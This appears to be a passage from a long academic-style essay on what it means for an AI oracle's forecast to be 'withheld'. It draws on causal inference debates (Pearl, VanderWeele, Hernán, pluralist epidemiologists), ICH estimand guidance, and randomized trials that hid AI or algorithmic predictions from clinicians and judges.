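With the first variable, every complete model still gives exactly one profit. One modeller may include an equation that posts a notice whenever the answer is missing and get 4.8, while another may leave the page blank and get 6. Both have applied do(X = x) correctly, but they disagree about what follows from a missing answer. An epidemiologist who asked them to describe the intervention would also be asking what happens when the answer is missing.

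The third variable removes the ambiguity, but an operator can only choose what appears on a page and cannot directly choose what investors believe. A forecast of company 20's profit under "investors act on no figure" is clear and would be useful in a larger calculation, but it doesn't describe any of the operator's options until somebody finds out which option leads investors to act on no figure.

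In Bengio and colleagues' model, *noprediction* is closest to the first variable. Formally it is an on-off marker attached to the released number, so it records that the system released nothing but does not specify what the person who asked will see. The model can represent that too, because it allows any statement about the world and so can include a variable for the notice. Bengio and colleagues could also split *noprediction* into several values, one for each way of abstaining. The guardrail would then have more than one baseline, and its designers would have to choose between them or compare all the options at once. In the bank example, comparing all three options leads to silence, at 2 per cent, provided that silence is possible.

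As written, *noprediction* covers "silence or refusal", and Pearl does not claim that such a phrase has one effect. His examples are "paint the wall red or blue" and "exercise at least half hour each day". In the 2018 paper, he writes that such actions produce a range of values unless someone adds further assumptions. For the bank, the range would be 2 to 4 per cent. *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by Pearl, extends his theory to such cases with *imaging*, which moves probability from each possible world to others in which the phrase is true. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, instead take a weighted average over the models that make the phrase true. Both results depend on how much probability goes to silence and how much to refusal. Pearl's position on vague actions is therefore close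 to that of VanderWeele and Hernán. His disagreement with Hernán and Taubman is about whether obesity is a vague action or a definite state.

### Cutting the link to the reader

Someone who shares Pearl's view could reply that, instead of setting the message, the modeller should cut the link in the causal model that represents the forecast's influence on its readers. The oracle can then write any forecast, readers behave as though it had written nothing, and no notice or blank page has to replace the forecast.

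A story in Pearl's comments on the 2015 post supports this view. A group of people step right or left according to which hand their leader raises, and the leader normally decides by reading a thermometer. Could we predict what the group would do if we persuaded the leader to ignore the thermometer and raise the right hand? A sceptic answers that the others may overhear us and change their behaviour. Pearl replies by supposing that we whisper. The group then reacts to the raised hand as it always has, because it does not care why the hand went up. He adds that the prediction still works if the whisper also changes how people respond, as long as we know how.

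Silent deletion resembles the whisper in that readers do not learn why the forecast is missing. But the leader in the story raises a hand, and the group already has a response to that. If the leader raised neither hand when everyone expected a signal, the model would need a further rule. Cutting the link to the reader also requires a further rule, because the forecast in company 20's profit formula still needs a value, or the formula needs a replacement. A zero or last quarter's figure would give the wrong profit, as they did when they appeared on the page. The 6 comes from the programmers' separate rule for erasure.

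Even so, the reply rules out some versions. In a model where investors do not react to the oracle's output, including its notices, a misread refusal cannot affect them, so 4.8 is excluded. The version with a rival's forecast remains, because that forecast reaches investors through a separate link, and if the rival publishes 6 the profit is still 7.8. The modeller can also cut that link, and then the links from newspapers that quote the rival, but each cut makes the imagined market less like the real one, and the theory gives no rule for where to stop.

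How much this matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that policymakers need to know what would happen if a policy were really put in place, side effects included. Pearl replied that his method can evaluate such policies too, if the model describes them. He added that scientists often want to know the ideal effect instead, because it carries over from one setting to another. A forecast of company 20's profit with the link cut is ideal in this sense, and suits people who want to know how the company would do undisturbed.

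A guardrail needs to calculate risk under the policy. A depositor who has typed a question about the bank will get some response, even if only an empty box, so the system cannot cut the link for that reader. If it calculates the risk after abstention with the link cut, it may well get 2 per cent, which is the risk under silence. It will then withhold the answer, but if the operator's software displays a refusal, the probability of a run will be 4 per cent.

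## The view that vague or impossible interventions can still support causal claims

Pearl lets a modeller set a variable that no person could set. Some epidemiologists and philosophers go further and hold that researchers can often establish a cause without stating any intervention. They call their position *pragmatic pluralism* because they want researchers to use whichever idea of causation suits the problem. If they are right, people could learn a good deal about the effect of delivering a forecast before agreeing on what it means to withhold one.

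### Causes that nobody can change

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, objected to an approach that they associate with Hernán, VanderWeele and Robins. They say its supporters accept a causal question only if somebody can specify an intervention, and in practice consider only interventions that people could carry out. This would exclude some obvious causes that nobody can stop, such as heatwaves, which cause deaths, and moving tectonic plates, which cause earthquakes.

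What people can do also changes. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. Inherited mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which raise the risk of breast cancer, are now in the same position. It would be odd to say that they will become causes only when somebody finds a treatment, and researchers who refused to study them until then would be less likely to find one. Vandenbroucke and colleagues think their opponents have confused what people can do with what they can conceive, and write that "there is a difference between specifying and doing." For example, nobody can arrange for a woman called Jane to have been born male, but we can imagine it.

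They also accuse Hernán and Taubman of a double standard for treating exercise as a better-defined cause than obesity. An hour of strenuous exercise could mean running, boxing or rugby, which may affect mortality differently. Even "running" is well specified only if sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and "sprinting" only if running 100 metres and 200 metres do. Whether these effects are the same is itself a causal question, so a researcher who had to answer every such question first could never begin.

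High blood pressure is their example of a cause whose vagueness does no harm. It can originate in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and different drugs lower it by different mechanisms, but patients generally benefit whichever drug they take. Doctors learned this by asking whether lowering blood pressure helps, without specifying how, and finding that the method made little difference. An oracle's operators could likewise withhold answers in whatever way was convenient and compare the profits. With company 20, the profit would be between 4.8 and 7.8 depending on the method, so they would learn that the method matters. The example therefore shows that one can start with a vague question, but not that the question will always have one answer.

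### Evidence without an intervention

The pluralists' case rests mostly on how scientists came to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some people inherit a constitution that disposes them both to smoke and to develop the disease. Only a trial that assigned young people to smoke for decades could have tested this directly, and it was 1996 before a study of identical twins, only one of whom smoked, found more lung cancer among the smokers. According to Vandenbroucke and colleagues, time trends had already refuted Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s, because lung cancer had increased within a few decades, much faster than a gene could spread. The rising trend was strong evidence against this rival explanation, even though such a trend is very weak evidence for any particular cause.

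Researchers can also rule out rival explanations with a *negative control*, a comparison in which the suspected cause could not have an effect. Women who smoked had worse pregnancy outcomes, but they may also have differed from other women in ways besides smoking. Fathers' smoking, however, had very little relation to the same outcomes, so the mothers' smoking was probably responsible.

Something similar might work for forecasts. Suppose an oracle forecasts both company profits and rainfall, and its readership grows every year. Rainfall does not respond to forecasts. If the oracle's errors shrink for profits but not for rainfall, its growing influence on investors is a plausible explanation, although the oracle may instead have become better at reading company accounts. Collecting this evidence would not require withholding any forecasts.

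Vandenbroucke and colleagues adopt a distinction between asking what an intervention would do, as people designing a policy must, and asking what brought a problem about, as people investigating it do. Suppose a published forecast of 10.5 raised company 20's profit to 10.5, and an auditor asks whether publication caused the profit to exceed 10. Profit would be at most 7.8 under any of the four ways of withholding the forecast, so the auditor can answer yes without choosing among them. But if an operator asks how much publication added to the profit, the answer ranges from 2.7 to 5.7, depending on how the forecast would have been withheld.

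In *Causal identification*, Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2016) described the demand for well-defined interventions as itself an intervention on epidemiology, with many good results and possible unintended consequences. Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith were more critical in the same year. One of their examples is pellagra, which investigators blamed on germs or contaminated food before they traced it to a lack of vitamin B3. They argued that a causal diagram cannot show which variables are missing from it, and that only biological and social knowledge can. A model that treats "the forecast was delivered" as a single on-off variable has the same weakness.

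Broadbent, the philosopher among Vandenbroucke and colleagues, also defends pluralism by appeal to *scientific realism*, the view that science tries to describe things that exist whether or not anyone has defined them well. People talked about the morning star and the evening star before they knew that both were Venus, and a person can truthfully report a dog bite without being able to define "dog". Similarly, an estimate of the effect of obesity can be an imprecise description of something real. Broadbent compares Hernán's position with that of the logical positivists, who thought a statement meaningless unless one could say which observations would verify it. He adds that researchers who specify an intervention still rely on background knowledge to decide which remaining differences are harmless, as they always have in ordinary observational studies.

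This is a good argument that vague causal claims have meaning, but it helps less with forecasts. A realist can say that investors' real dispositions determine company 20's profit after a silent deletion, a refusal or any other fully described event. But those dispositions do not determine which event the words "without the forecast" refer to. In the Venus example, both names referred to one planet, whereas here the profits of 6, 6.6, 4.8 and 7.8 are all equally real.

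### The reply about feasibility

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, replied to both critiques that hardly anyone holds the position being criticized. They say researchers who use potential outcomes want hypothetical interventions to be specific, but need them to be feasible only when a study is meant to guide an immediate policy decision. They call the distinction between specifying an intervention and carrying it out uncontentious.

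Daniel and colleagues instead require a hypothetical intervention to be *non-invasive*, meaning that setting everyone's exposure to x would not change the outcomes of people who already had x. Silently deleting forecasts meets this condition because it changes nothing for a company that never had one. Publicly refusing to forecast fails it, because a notice about a company that nobody had been forecasting could alarm its investors. If no single intervention is non-invasive, they allow a mixture of interventions, as in VanderWeele and Hernán's work on averages. They concede that the effect of such a mixture has limited value for immediate policy decisions, but think it is relevant to scientific understanding.

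Daniel and colleagues' main example of useful research on an impossible intervention is a study by Bekaert and colleagues of infections that patients catch in intensive care. The study estimates how many patients would have died if all such infections had been avoided, which no hospital can achieve. Any real measure that prevented infections would probably have other effects too, so its effect on deaths could differ from the estimate. Daniel and colleagues still regard the estimate as informative about the harm the infections themselves do.

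Daniel and colleagues treat genes differently from body weight and race. Like VanderWeele, they think a different gene is specific enough to imagine, because a person inherits a BRCA1 mutation at a definite moment and everything else at that moment could have stayed the same. For race, the phrase "had they been Afro-Caribbean" leaves open whether the change dates from conception and which family raises the child. They think epidemiologists usually want to know something else, such as the effect of how other people perceive a person's race.

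They also distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by, say, 20 per cent. The second requires a much clearer account of what the exposure is. The smoking debate was mainly about the first kind of claim, so Fisher's critics could show that smoking was a cause without saying exactly how people would have come not to smoke. An oracle that forecasts company 20's profit has to produce a number, so the smoking case, which is the pluralists' best example, applies to it only partly. Daniel and colleagues add that Vandenbroucke and colleagues chose successes and left out the many cases in which informal reasoning misled people, which is a fair criticism of any argument from history.

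The critics had some grounds for their reading on feasibility. Vandenbroucke and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who did not count an earthquake as an intervention because humans cannot cause one, whereas the philosopher James Woodward does. VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues had made the same protest about feasibility in an earlier letter. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed the clarification in their *Authors' Reply* to that letter and two others, but thought it created a new problem. If an intervention need not be something people can do, it seems to be just a change in the value of a variable, and then one could change obesity itself instead of exercise.

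Broadbent and colleagues distinguished three positions on whether states such as obesity and race are causes. The first, which is how they read Hernán and Taubman, is that these states are not causes without a well-defined intervention. The second, which seemed to be the position in the letter, is that these states may be causes that the theory has not yet dealt with. The third, their own, is that these states are causes that broader approaches can accommodate but the theory as it is developing cannot. They acknowledged that this is close to the position in the letter. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much an estimate is worth when nobody can say which change it describes.

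Applied researchers get conflicting advice about whether interventions must be well defined. In *Inconsistent consistency* (2025), Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios, Schwartz and colleagues evaluated this assumption in applied epidemiological research. *Consistency*, a preprint for psychologists, presents the condition as a foundation of causal inference. It criticizes psychologists for tending to study whether time spent on social media predicts well-being when they have to advise on questions such as whether to ban it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* restricts the condition to studies of what would happen under a well-defined manipulation. According to *Estimating the causal effects of income on health*, there is a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology meets the condition in the strictest sense, so researchers should decide which variations are a problem and say which ones their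 estimate includes. A forecast "as if undelivered" concerns a manipulation, so none of the last three papers would exempt it from the condition, though the last would tolerate some vagueness if the operator declared it.

### Four kinds of undelivered forecast

*Types of causes* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) divides causes into events, states that people can modify and states that they cannot. Undelivered forecasts are all events that fail to occur, so they need a different classification. They differ in how much of the world would have to change to prevent delivery. The table applies each view in the dispute to four cases.

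| Case | Specify the intervention first | Average the versions | Use the causal model | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine deletes the forecast before anyone reads it (routine) | Clear, and the data exist | Clear, even without a log of methods | Clear, and records can check it | Clear |
| Every forecaster is silent for a year (possible, but untried) | Clear once somebody writes a protocol | No outcomes to average | Clear if the equations still hold under total silence | Indirect evidence can support an estimate |
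| Nobody ever built the system (needs a different history) | Unclear until somebody says why not | The weights over reasons are guesses | Depends on where the modeller changes history | Meaningful, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| People read the forecast and act as if they had not (doubtful meaning) | Unclear, perhaps permanently | No policy leads to it | Definite if the modeller cuts the link to readers | Imaginable, with almost no evidence |

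A year without forecasts would require only an agreement between forecasters, but erasing forecasts one at a time would never reveal its effect. Company 20's undisturbed profit of 6 already includes whatever human analysts contribute, so the profit might be different if they stopped forecasting too. The equations of a causal model would be based on a market that always had some forecasts, and nobody would know whether the equations still described investors' behavior when there were none.

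The pluralists' methods seem most useful here. Some small companies have no analysts, strikes occasionally stop newspapers, and government shutdowns delay official statistics. Each is poor evidence on its own, since small companies differ from large ones and a shutdown brings political trouble. But these biases have little in common, so similar effects across all the comparisons would give some confidence in an estimate for total silence. Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this *triangulation*.

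The hypothetical in which nobody built the system can be as clear as one about a gene or as unclear as one about a change of race. Suppose a committee decided to fund the system by a single vote. We can imagine one member voting the other way while everything before the vote stays the same, much as we can imagine a child not inheriting a mutation. VanderWeele would presumably accept this as a clear hypothetical. But after the vote, the engineers might join a rival and build a similar system two years later. Company 20's profit would then be 6 in the years before the rival's launch and 7.8 afterwards, if the rival forecasts 6. A legal ban on such systems would keep the profit at 6 throughout, unless investors took the ban as bad news.

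Pearl's operator does not settle which of these histories the modeller means. If the modeller removes the system from this year's equations, the model describes a market in which people built the system, came to rely on it and then lost it. To represent a world that never had the system, the modeller has to change the vote and recalculate everything that followed. A pluralist would probably look at company profits from before the launch, and would then have to rule out other changes since then as causes of any difference.

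In the last case, people read the forecast but behave as if they had not. The same structure occurs in *mediation analysis*, which separates the part of an effect that works through some intermediate step from the rest. Let A be 1 if investors read the forecast and 0 if they do not, and let M(a) be the figure they act on in each case. The quantity is

Y(1, M(0)),

the profit if investors read the forecast but acted on the figure they would have used without it. The *natural direct effect* of reading is then

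𝔼{Y(1, M(0))} − 𝔼{Y(0, M(0))}.

No experiment could produce Y(1, M(0)) by design, because the same investors would have to read the forecast and do what they would have done without reading it. Daniel and colleagues report that some critics reject natural effects for this reason, while most researchers in their field keep them because the questions are important. So even people who use the formal approach disagree about interventions that are impossible in principle.

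For company 20, Y(1, M(0)) is 6 if M(0) is "none". But M(0) depends on why investors would not have read the forecast, so the profit could again be 6.6, 4.8 or 7.8. Anyone who asks the system to assume that people ignore its answer therefore has to specify both how the answer would have gone unread and why people ignore it. Investors who think the forecast is a lie may behave differently from investors whom a court has forbidden to use it.

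### Scenarios that the data rule out

Pluralists can reasonably say that an impossible intervention still has a meaning. A trained system needs something more, which is that its data leave the scenario some probability. Otherwise the result is zero divided by zero, which is why Bengio and colleagues require the scenario to be consistent. Let D be the system's data, s the imagined scenario and h the event in question. Training rewards the network for an answer q that satisfies

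q · P(s | D) = P(h and s | D).

If the scenario has a nonzero probability, only one value of q satisfies the equation, and Bengio and colleagues expect the network to approach that value as they train it with more computing power. If the data exclude the scenario, both sides of the equation are zero whatever q is, so more computing power cannot help. They also propose confidence intervals to show how far the network may be from the right probability, with stricter safety thresholds when the intervals are wide. But an excluded scenario has no right probability for an interval to contain.

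Vagueness and impossibility cause different problems. "The forecast was not delivered" is vague, but the data probably contain many undelivered forecasts, so the system can return a definite average. "Nobody ever built this system" may be much more precise, but if the system's data include its own documentation and news about its launch, it has evidence that the statement is false. If it treats that evidence as certain, the scenario has probability zero. A scenario in which a published forecast influences nothing could also be impossible if the data describe trading programs that react to every forecast automatically, even though people quite often read forecasts and ignore them.

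Rare scenarios are difficult too. Suppose the system gives a scenario a probability of one in a million, and the scenario together with a bank run a probability of two in ten million. The probability of a bank run given the scenario is then 20 per cent. If the network overestimates the joint probability by one in ten million, its estimate will be 30 per cent. An error of the same size would make no visible difference to the estimate for a scenario that happens one time in ten.

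Each detail that makes a scenario more precise also lowers its probability or at best leaves it unchanged. Epidemiologists have the same problem with positivity. Daniel and colleagues quote advice that defining an exposure more precisely increases the risk that some groups contain nobody who received it, so researchers have to compromise.

Bengio and colleagues describe the undefined cases as avoidable. One way to avoid them is to ask as if from an earlier date and leave out all later data, but the system would then have no information about how investors have behaved since. Another is to set the scenario with Pearl's operator instead of conditioning on it, because P(h | do(s)) does not require s to be compatible with what happened. For a system that nobody built, the modeller would use the data to learn about investors and the economy, change the funding vote, and calculate forwards from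 there. In Wang and colleagues' vocabulary this is a real counterfactual, unlike the counterfactual oracle's question. Its answer is definite but depends on equations for a market nobody has observed. Even if those equations are doubtful, the answer is preferable to one that could be any number, because people can examine the equations.

### Drug regulators and hypothetical patients

Drug regulators have had to decide how far trials may rely on hypothetical scenarios. In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, added a supplement called E9(R1) to its statistical guideline. It concerns the *estimand*, an exact description of the treatment effect that a trial should estimate. The supplement, as quoted in a presentation by Bretz (2025), describes a treatment effect as a comparison between patients' outcomes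 and what would have happened to the same patients under different treatment.

Events after treatment begins can complicate this comparison. ICH's training material calls them *intercurrent events* and lists rescue medication, stopping the treatment, and death as examples. It separates them from missing values, such as the results of a patient who withdraws from the study, which are a limitation of the data and not part of the question. One way to handle an intercurrent event is to count the outcome regardless of it. Another is a *hypothetical strategy*, which is to estimate what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred.

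ICH (2020) requires sponsors to make the scenario clear. Its example, "if the patient does not take additional medication", is ambiguous because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. Withholding a forecast is similarly ambiguous, because investors can turn to a substitute. Suppose that in a quarter of the erased episodes they buy a rival's forecast of 6 for company 20, and that otherwise they act on no figure. The average profit is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 7.8 = 6.45, which is the result of withholding the forecast as it happens in practice.

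If investors had felt no need for a substitute, the profit would have been 6 every time. If they had looked for one and found nobody selling forecasts, some might have become alarmed. Suppose half of them then act as if company 20 had a forecast of 1, for a profit of 5.4. The average profit is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5.4 = 5.85. "If investors had not bought a rival's forecast" could describe either case, so the average profit could be 6 or 5.85.

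ICH also treats some hypothetical scenarios as more useful than others. A trial may have to offer a rescue medication for ethical reasons, and regulators may well want to know how patients would have fared without it. They are much less interested in how patients would have fared if a drug had not caused the side effect that made them stop taking it, unless somebody can explain why and how things would be different in ordinary practice. By this standard, a year without forecasters would be a useful scenario, because we can describe how it would come about. A scenario in which readers see a forecast but act as if they had not would need an explanation, which nobody has yet given.

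Even when a hypothetical scenario is clear, people may disagree about whether to use it. In cancer trials, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, and manufacturers have proposed estimating how long these patients would have lived without switching. IQWiG and NICE, the bodies that assess new medicines for the German and English health systems, seem to differ on whether to accept such estimates.

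## What trials that hide a prediction can show

The four profits for company 20 come from invented rules, so they are not evidence of whether real people respond differently to a deleted forecast, a refusal or an outage. Trials in hospitals and courts offer some evidence. In these trials, software or staff work out a prediction for every case, but the decision-maker sees it only in some cases, chosen at random. The hidden predictions resemble the counterfactual oracle's erased answers. But the doctors and judges who do not see a prediction usually know that it exists, and they see many others.

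### Silent alerts in six hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It has no symptoms and doctors often miss it, so many hospitals use software that checks laboratory results and warns staff. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such a warning on 6,030 adults in six American hospitals. The warning reports a condition the patient already has, so it is closer to a diagnosis than a forecast, but the trial is relevant here because it hid the warning from staff for some of the patients.

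When a clinician opened the chart of a patient with the condition, the software enrolled the patient and drew a random number to decide whether to display alerts. For 3,059 patients, a pop-up appeared each time anyone authorised to write orders opened the chart. For the other 2,971, the software logged "silent" alerts without displaying them. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of the patients with visible alerts had died, needed dialysis or got worse, against 20.9 per cent of those with silent ones. Staff did notice the pop-ups, since they recorded the condition for 70 per cent of the patients with visible alerts and 63 per cent of the others.

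In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 patients, 15.6 per cent of patients with visible alerts died, against 8.6 per cent of those with silent ones. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference. They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

The trial silently deleted alerts for individual control patients, in hospitals where staff saw alerts for about half of such patients. Staff had also attended talks on the condition and the alert before the trial. Control patients may therefore have fared better or worse than patients in a hospital without alerts. Staff could have learned from other patients' alerts to look for the condition, which would make the alert seem less useful than it is. Wilson and colleagues expected some of this and enlarged the trial by 20 per cent,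 though they acknowledge that a larger sample does not remove the bias. But staff used to pop-ups could also take a chart without one as a sign that the kidneys are fine, which would harm control patients and make the alert seem more useful than it is.

Wilson and colleagues have some evidence on how far the silent group differed from a hospital without alerts. Two years before the trial, 8.6 per cent of such patients at the non-teaching hospitals died, the same share as in the silent group there. This is reassuring but imprecise, because that silent group had only 386 patients and its underlying death rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 11 per cent. The records of diagnoses, however, suggest a difference. Staff recorded the condition for 63 per cent of the silent group, whereas earlier research had found that hospitals record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it.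 The talks or the other patients' alerts may have made staff more attentive, although the two figures come from different studies and may not be comparable.

A before-and-after comparison uses patients treated before alerts were introduced as its control group, so other patients' alerts cannot affect them. Wilson and colleagues cite one with 64,512 patients, in which deaths fell from 10.2 to 9.4 per cent after the introduction of a support system for kidney injury. Care may have improved for other reasons, though deaths among patients without kidney injury did not change. They also cite a British trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, which introduced its measures in stages and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths. The systems also differed, so the choice of control group may not be the only reason for the different results.

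Reports of such studies often obscure these differences by using a single label. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that, compared with "standard care", alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, compared an alert and a package of care with "usual care" in 2,208 patients and found changes in treatment but no better outcomes. "Standard care" and "usual care" are as vague as "the forecast was not delivered", because they can mean a silent alert, a hospital that never had alerts or a ward whose staff have just attended a talk about them.

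### A risk score for every second case

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that hid a prediction from a judge in some cases. The prediction came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even.

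In the first analysis, of 1,891 people, the judge accepted a signed promise from 705 of the 948 whose scores were on a printout and 705 of the 943 whose scores were not, so the printout made almost no difference to how often the judge did so overall. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed nearly the same data in more detail. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 75 per cent of cases with a printout and 70 per cent without, but made wrong decisions equally often in both groups. The 70 per cent figure could be calculated only because staff had also worked out the scores that the judge did not see.

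In this version of withholding, the judge can see which cases lack a printout, because the other half have one. The case number determines who gets a printout, so a missing one gives the judge no information about the defendant. But the judge may apply lessons from the printouts to defendants without one. Imai and colleagues assume that this does not happen. They tested the assumption by checking whether the judge decided differently after a hearing date with many printouts than after one with few, and found no sign of a difference over 274 dates (p = 0.71).

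The test is weak, as they admit. In their simulations, an effect had to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7 for the test to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The test also could not detect a lasting change. If the judge learned in the first month how the scores weigh a criminal record, and judged everyone that way from then on, decisions would be the same after a date with many printouts as after a date with few.

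Both analyses also assume that a score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This is reasonable in a court, where defendants may not know whether the judge had a printout. In both trials, the person who reads the prediction is not the person it is about. But investors in company 20 both read the forecast and produce the profit, so hiding it from them could have a larger effect than hiding a score from a judge.

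### Staff who have seen other predictions

Studies of colonoscopy provide more direct evidence that exposure to a system can change how people work without it. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

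All of these patients had a colonoscopy without AI, so their records would show the same treatment. If exposure to the software caused the drop, "without AI" has two versions with different outcomes. According to the review, seasonal variation, trends over time or a different mix of patients could explain the drop instead.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find such a drop. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it and after its removal. The less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 per cent of patients before, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding one were almost the same after removal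 as before exposure (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. The confidence interval is wide, and some doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while their centres used it on others, and the Norwegian doctors lost access to it altogether. Doctors who are used to relying on the software might concentrate less in a procedure without it, and recover once they know they will no longer have it. Neither study assigned the order of its phases at random, so this is only a conjecture.

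Exposure can also improve people's work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to a tool based on a large language model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without. The tool shows a red pop-up when it detects a serious problem. During the study, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid serious mistakes before any warning.

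If the clinics had chosen at random which visits got the tool, the same clinicians would have carried this improvement into their visits without the tool, and the trial would have understated the benefit. Giving the tool to some clinicians and not others avoids most of this problem. But many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version, because the clinics introduced one in February 2024 and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

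*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers gave each clinician AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, and used the decisions made without advice to represent unaided clinicians. Unless the unaided case came first, however, the clinician had already seen the AI's advice on other patients. Comparing the unaided cases that came first with those that came later would give an estimate of how much that earlier advice affected unaided decisions.

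### Refusals, other forecasters and unread predictions

Other trials withhold predictions in ways that resemble the remaining versions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) concerns a medical AI that abstains on some cases. Participants judged three cases without AI, then six with it, and were randomly assigned to see either every prediction or a system that sometimes abstained. Abstaining reduced the harm done by *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but it increased false negatives. Participants who saw abstentions had therefore judged cases without a prediction both when there was no AI and when the AI abstained. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to any difference between the two.

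*AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* compares doctors who got a prototype presented as AI with two other groups, one that got a standard heart-risk calculator and one that got no support. The calculator is the equivalent of a second oracle. Comparing the AI only with no support would attribute to the AI any benefit that the calculator would also have produced.

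*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving control groups a placeholder with the same screen layout and the AI features disabled. This separates the effect of the AI from the effect of a better screen. But the trial then compares the AI with a placeholder, which may not be the alternative an operator has in mind. The guidelines also warn that in online studies, people in the control group can easily use another AI tool, much as investors might buy a rival's forecast.

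Showing a prediction also has different versions. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* followed 76 people with failing kidney transplants. For half of them, the medical record also included an AI estimate of the risk of losing the transplant within a year. About 39 per cent of these patients and 40 per cent of the others reported a conversation about what to do if the transplant failed. Doctors seem to have used the tool little, and showing an estimate that they don't open is hardly different from hiding it.

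| Study | What people without the prediction received | Version of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | A logged alert that did not appear on screen | Silent deletion for one patient, with alerts for others |
| Imai and colleagues | No printout | A visible gap in one case, with scores in others |
| Budzyń and colleagues | A colonoscopy without AI, before or after its introduction | Never exposed, or a gap among assisted procedures |
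| Pedersen and colleagues | A colonoscopy without AI, before use or after removal | Never exposed, or switched off for good |
| Korom and colleagues | A clinician without access | The whole tool withheld from one person |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Cases before AI, then abstentions | Not yet exposed, then refusal |
| *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* | Nothing, or a standard calculator | No system, or another forecaster |

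### A trial with several control groups

None of these studies randomized cases among silence, a refusal, a switched-off system and a dummy message. A trial could do so by randomizing both hospitals and patients. It would first randomize which hospitals install the software and, among those, the share p of patients whose predictions staff see. Within each hospital that has the software, it would then randomize what staff see for each patient: the prediction, nothing, a notice that the system declines to give a prediction, a notice that it is offline, or a dummy message of the same size that contains no prediction.

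Let Y(v, p) be a patient's outcome if staff see version v about that patient in a hospital where they see predictions for a share p of patients, and let Y(none, 0) be the outcome in a hospital without the software. The full effect of a visible prediction then splits into two parts:

𝔼{Y(shown, p)} − 𝔼{Y(none, 0)} = [𝔼{Y(shown, p)} − 𝔼{Y(silent, p)}] + [𝔼{Y(silent, p)} − 𝔼{Y(none, 0)}].

Wilson and colleagues measured the part in the first pair of brackets. The part in the second pair is the *spillover*, the effect that other patients' predictions have on a patient whose own prediction is hidden. The Polish figures show how much it could matter. Suppose exposure caused the whole drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and doctors with the software found adenomas in 30 per cent of patients (an invented figure). A trial that hid the software's output for some patients would report a gain of 7.6 percentage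 points, but a centre that installed the software would gain only 1.6.

A real system refuses to make a prediction for a reason, such as low confidence. If the software in a trial refuses at random, staff will learn not to infer anything about the patient from a refusal. A better design would let the system apply its usual rule for refusing, then show staff a notice for some of the refused patients, chosen at random, and nothing for the others. Because the two groups would differ only by chance before the notice, any systematic difference between them afterward would be the effect of the notice.

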